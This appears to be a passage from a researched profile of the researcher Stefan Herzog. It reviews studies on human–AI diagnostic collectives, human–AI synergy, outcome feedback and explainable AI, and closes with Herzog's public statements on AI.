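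According to the competing interest statement in Zöller and colleagues, two of the thirteen authors co-founded the Human Dx platform and have personal financial interests in it. Three more are consultants for the project, and another three used to work for it. Herzog, Kurvers and Trianni declared no such ties. These interests are a reason to want a replication with cases from outside Human Dx, though they do not invalidate the results.

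Using the method in a clinic would also require several independent opinions and a record of each source's past accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which Kurvers co-wrote but Herzog did not, proposes a simpler rule for choices between two options. One person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

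All five models date from 2024 or earlier and are now old. This matters because part of Zöller and colleagues' argument for keeping physicians involved was that LLMs hallucinate (make up false information), are biased and lack common sense. They wrote that these flaws may be inherent, so better architectures, more data or more human feedback might not fix them. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Herzog drew a similar practical conclusion: "It's not about replacing humans with machines."

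Newer systems diagnose written cases far more accurately than physicians. The model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. These cases differed from those on Human Dx, so the percentages cannot be compared directly with those from 2025.

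The progress is strong evidence that inherent flaws don't keep LLMs from diagnosing written cases better than physicians. It is weaker evidence about the flaws themselves, because a model can get more cases right and still make up facts in the cases it gets wrong, or give worse answers for some groups of patients.

How much a physician contributes to a hybrid collective depends on how often the physician knows the answer when the model does not, whether or not the models' flaws are permanent. The 2025 figures imply that a physician could supply a diagnosis the model missed in about 20% of all cases for the weakest model, but only about 10% for the strongest. If this pattern continues, the benefit of adding a physician will shrink as models improve.

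A newer comparison suggests that the gap in accuracy can now be large. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an AI system called Doctorina ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than each of eight physicians on the same primary care cases, by margins of 7 to 47 percentage points. Each physician was compared with it on only about 30 cases, so the individual margins are uncertain. The value of a hybrid collective also depends on how often a physician knows the answer when Doctorina misses it, which these margins don't measure.

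*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two randomized trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which physicians with AI did better than physicians without it but did not clearly beat AI alone. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that human oversight is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" where AI alone is consistently better than humans. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care, epocrates notes, and nearly all their evidence comes from written or simulated cases.

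The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is about people. That is a reason to have a doctor present, but it doesn't show that the doctor makes the diagnosis more accurate.

The trials tested a different arrangement from the 2025 study, so they do not refute it. A physician who sees a model's answer and makes the final decision can reject the answer even when it is right. In a hybrid collective, the physician's opinion is one input among several, and its weight can fall as the models improve. With suitable weights, including a physician who rarely improves the collective's diagnosis should do little harm.

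None of these newer studies pools independent diagnoses from physicians with those of current models, so it remains unknown whether a physician would still improve the diagnoses of the best models. To find out, researchers could run newer models on the same cases, for which 40,762 physician diagnoses already exist.

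## How people learn from AI advice, and Herzog's public views on AI

Hybrid collectives keep human and AI judgments separate, but more commonly, an AI system gives advice and a person decides whether to follow it. Developers often add explanations to help people judge the advice. In *Boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence* (*Decision*, 2024), Herzog and Matija Franklin argued that people can also learn from these explanations and make better decisions themselves.

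### Explanations that teach

Some AI models are simple enough for people to follow. For the others, researchers have developed methods that explain the output of a model after its training. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, distinguishes three common types of explanation ("XAI" stands for explainable AI):

- Feature attribution shows how much each piece of information contributed to the output.
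- A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have led to a different output.
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data.

Franklin outlined how explanations could work as boosts in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Global explanations, which describe what influences a model's output across all cases, may improve people's own predictions. Counterfactual explanations can train people to recognize when their AI tool is likely to make a mistake.

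Suppose a bank's AI system recommends rejecting a loan. If the loan officer learns only that the applicant's income counted against the loan, that explanation justifies a single decision. A global explanation lists the features that best predict repayment across thousands of loans, which the officer can use to assess the next application. A counterfactual might show that the system would have approved the same application from a different postcode. If the officer knows that postcodes are poor predictors of repayment in this town, they have a reason to distrust the system in similar cases.

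A research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has used AI to create lessons in decision-making. Its software discovers good planning strategies and describes them in a form people can follow. The group's *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) reports that these descriptions helped people make more farsighted decisions.

The most direct way to test whether an explanation has taught people anything is to take the AI away and see if they still decide better. Most research on AI advice instead measures how well people do while they have the AI's help.

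### Why people with AI advice often do worse than the AI

Human-AI synergy means that a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) call the conditions that make this possible "complementarity".

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone. They tended to do better than that partner when it was the person, and worse when it was the AI. AI explanations made no clear difference.

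The review measured synergy with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people get 70% of cases right alone, the AI gets 80%, and people with the AI's advice get 77%. If the spread is 10 percentage points, synergy is (77 − 80)/10 = −0.3, even though the advice raised people's accuracy by 7 points.

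The review's average compares the human-AI combination only with the better of the two working alone. People with AI advice generally do better than people without it. The marketing site Martech Zone gives the average as *g* = −0.23 and wrongly concludes that humans and AI do worse together than "either working alone."

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show where the accuracy is lost. Kurvers is one of the paper's four authors, but Herzog is not. The study used 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting deepfakes. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases it disagreed with people's own judgment and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong.

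When the AI disagreed with them, people usually kept their own answer. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. The table uses these averages to estimate roughly how many out of 100 cases each method gets right, assuming that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. It includes the hybrid confirmation tree, which uses a second person as a tiebreaker.

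| Method | Right when person and AI agree | Right when they disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 56 | 13 | 69 |
| Person with AI advice | 56 | 17.5 | 73.5 |
| AI alone | 56 | 21 | 77 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 56 | 21 | 77 |

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But by this rough count, it only matches the AI on average. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

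The same numbers show what people would have to learn in order to beat the AI. Let *u* be the share of correct advice that people adopt when they disagree with the AI, and *v* the share of wrong advice that they reject. They correct 13*v* of the AI's errors per 100 cases and lose 21(1 − *u*) of its correct answers. Synergy is therefore positive only if

13*v* > 21(1 − *u*).

If people still rejected 80% of the wrong advice, they would have to adopt slightly more than half of the correct advice, instead of 34%.

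To do better than a more accurate AI, people have to learn which advice to reject. People who cannot tell good advice from bad adopt both equally often, so 1 − *u* equals *v*, and the condition becomes 13*v* > 21*v*, which is impossible. Trusting the AI more brings them closer to its accuracy but never above it.

### The reanalysis with Julian Berger

Julian Berger, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Adaptive Rationality, was the second author of the 2025 diagnosis study. Berger and Herzog then led a reanalysis of the 74 studies in the Vaccaro review, with ten co-authors including Hertwig and Kurvers. It appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026, but the figures below come from the August preprint, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026).

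Berger and colleagues argue, as Herzog and Hertwig did in objecting to the case for nudging, that people look less competent than they are because researchers give them little chance to learn. They therefore recorded whether each experiment offered practice, how many cases participants judged, and whether participants received outcome feedback (the correct answer after making a decision).

The typical experiment had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any of their conditions, and none experimentally compared participants who received it with participants who didn't. In an earlier survey of 124 studies on human-AI decisions, only six provided feedback.

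The 74 studies contain 370 effect sizes, each comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. Berger and colleagues estimated average synergy with and without feedback, using a method that also corrects for publication bias. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true average if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
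|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 effects | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 effects |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects |

The clearest result is that people who received explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone. With both explanations and feedback, synergy tended to be positive, but the interval includes zero. The estimated difference in synergy between these two conditions is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no discernible difference.

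Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people check how reliable the AI is. Suppose an AI classifies product reviews as positive or negative and highlights the words it relied on. After seeing the correct answers for some reviews, a user might notice that the AI is often wrong when it highlights "great" in a sarcastic review. The mistakes would seem random without the highlights. But a user who never saw the correct answers might not notice the mistakes at all, and the highlights could make a wrong answer look well founded.

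### Why the comparison cannot show cause

Berger and colleagues compared results across different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. For example, researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen tasks at which people were closer to the AI's level, or recruited more motivated participants. The Vaccaro review had already found that synergy depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

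To check for this, Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the other characteristics recorded in the review. The effects kept the same direction every time. This makes it less likely that any one of these characteristics explains the result, but several together, or one that the review did not record, still could.

The evidence is also more limited than 24 effects might suggest. Only four of the ten feedback studies included AI explanations, according to the preprint's supplement. Their tasks were predicting whether offenders would reoffend, labeling images, classifying pictures of leaves and livers, and working on a mix of product reviews and law school admission questions. Effects from the same study share participants, an AI system and a task, so they provide less evidence than the same number of effects from separate studies.

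The title of Berger's web page about the project, *Human learning creates human-AI synergy*, is a causal claim, but the paper describes the results as correlational and calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. In such an experiment, everyone would do the same task with the same AI and be randomly assigned to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

Berger and colleagues think their estimates may be too low because most studies average over all cases, including early ones that participants judged before they had learned much. More direct evidence of learning comes from three datasets with results for each case, in which participants learned to align with a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. However, learning to follow a better AI only reduces the loss from ignoring good advice. Positive synergy also requires people to recognize the AI's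 mistakes.

Feedback works best when it is accurate and quick, and when the available information predicts the outcome. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Jessica Hullman and colleagues, whom the preprint cites, argue that some studies of AI advice made learning impossible because participants had too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If so, the poor results in those studies do not show that people are bad at using advice.

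### Other evidence on AI explanations

Haag's meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks is less encouraging about explanations. People who received AI advice with explanations did moderately better than people without any help (*g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone (*g* = 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the gain from explanations fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

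These values are compatible with the reanalysis. Haag compared people who had explanations with people who had only the advice, while Berger and colleagues compared the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. Explanations can make people slightly more accurate even if they remain less accurate than the AI.

Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation. Counterfactuals, which Franklin had proposed as boosts, had an estimated effect of −0.02. But Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, since learning in one condition could affect performance in the next. Haag also excluded studies that showed people explanations only after a task, to prepare them for another one. Both choices make the results easier to compare, but they remove much of the evidence on whether explanations teach. The meta-analysis gives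 good reason to doubt that explanations improve the decisions they accompany, but it is a weak test of Herzog and Franklin's argument.

Professional knowledge might replace some of the missing feedback, because experts can check an explanation against what they already know. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reasoned this way in *Explainable AI improves task performance*. They tested explanations with experts working in their own fields and reported that the explanations improved the experts' performance.

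Expertise does not always have this effect. In the dermatology data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues used, explanations did not make specialists more accurate than AI advice alone. The confirmation tree improved accuracy by 3 percentage points. Across 16 comparisons with explained advice, the tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, so a second person was almost guessing and of little use as a tiebreaker.

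Some of the other comparisons used beer and book reviews from a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which is also one of the four studies in the reanalysis with both explanations and feedback. In these comparisons, the tree, which keeps the human and AI judgments independent, did no worse than explained advice and often did better, even though people had both aids to learning. The advantage of learning would have to appear over more cases than a short experiment allows, or in what people can do without the AI.

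The studies that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed contain little evidence of either kind. About 90% of the effects came from single-session experiments, and all came from laboratory or online settings. The review also covers only experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, as Martech Zone notes, so their AI systems are now old. More recent work has not shown a general benefit from humans working with AI either. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of checking whether social science research is reproducible, and teams with AI assistance did not outperform teams without AI.

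### Herzog's public statements on AI

Herzog is one of 28 authors of a 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* article on LLMs and collective intelligence, with Jason Burton as lead author. The article sets out a joint position, so individual points may not reflect what Herzog himself would emphasize. According to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, the authors expect LLMs to help groups by translating, assisting with writing, suggesting ideas and summarizing different opinions. This may let people join discussions they could not easily take part in before.

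The authors also warn that people may stop contributing to shared sources such as Wikipedia if they can ask a chatbot instead. LLMs learn from text available online, so their answers may leave out minority views and create a false impression of agreement. This could also weaken the wisdom of crowds, because averaging people's judgments cannot remove errors that many of them take from the same model. The authors recommend that developers disclose the sources of their training data and that outside auditors monitor them.

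Herzog's statements are mostly about how people should work with AI. In the June 2025 Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release on the diagnosis study, Herzog argued against replacing people and called AI "a complementary tool that unfolds its full potential in collective decision-making." The Vaccaro review suggests that whether AI complements people well depends on the task and on how they work together, since people who used AI often did worse than the AI alone when it was the stronger partner.

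On 11 September 2025, Herzog posted on Bluesky about the risks of chatbots that adapt to individual users, and linked to the article on hypercustomization. In undated statements on the institute's website and a personal website, Herzog describes a broader aim of "ensuring AI supports (rather than erodes) human competences."

Herzog's most detailed comments accompanied the reanalysis on 15 October 2026. In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Herzog says that conversations with chatbots could help people learn by making it easier to give them personal feedback and explanations. But people also need to find out what is correct, and "a chatbot's answers can be wrong and do not constitute independent feedback."

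For example, a student who asks a chatbot to solve a problem and then to check the solution may get the same mistake twice. An answer key or a measured result is better feedback because it does not depend on the chatbot. When the 74 studies included feedback, it was mostly the correct answer after every case, so their results cannot show what happens when the adviser also supplies the corrections.

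In the same statement, Herzog warned that cognitive offloading, or handing mental work over to a tool, could hinder learning or even cause people to lose skills in the medium and long term. The reanalysis does not test this concern, because it measures how well people perform together with an AI, mostly in a single session. Someone who learns to accept a better AI's advice without much thought will make fewer mistakes at work, but will also get less practice and may do worse when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

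Herzog appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or on catastrophic risks from AI.
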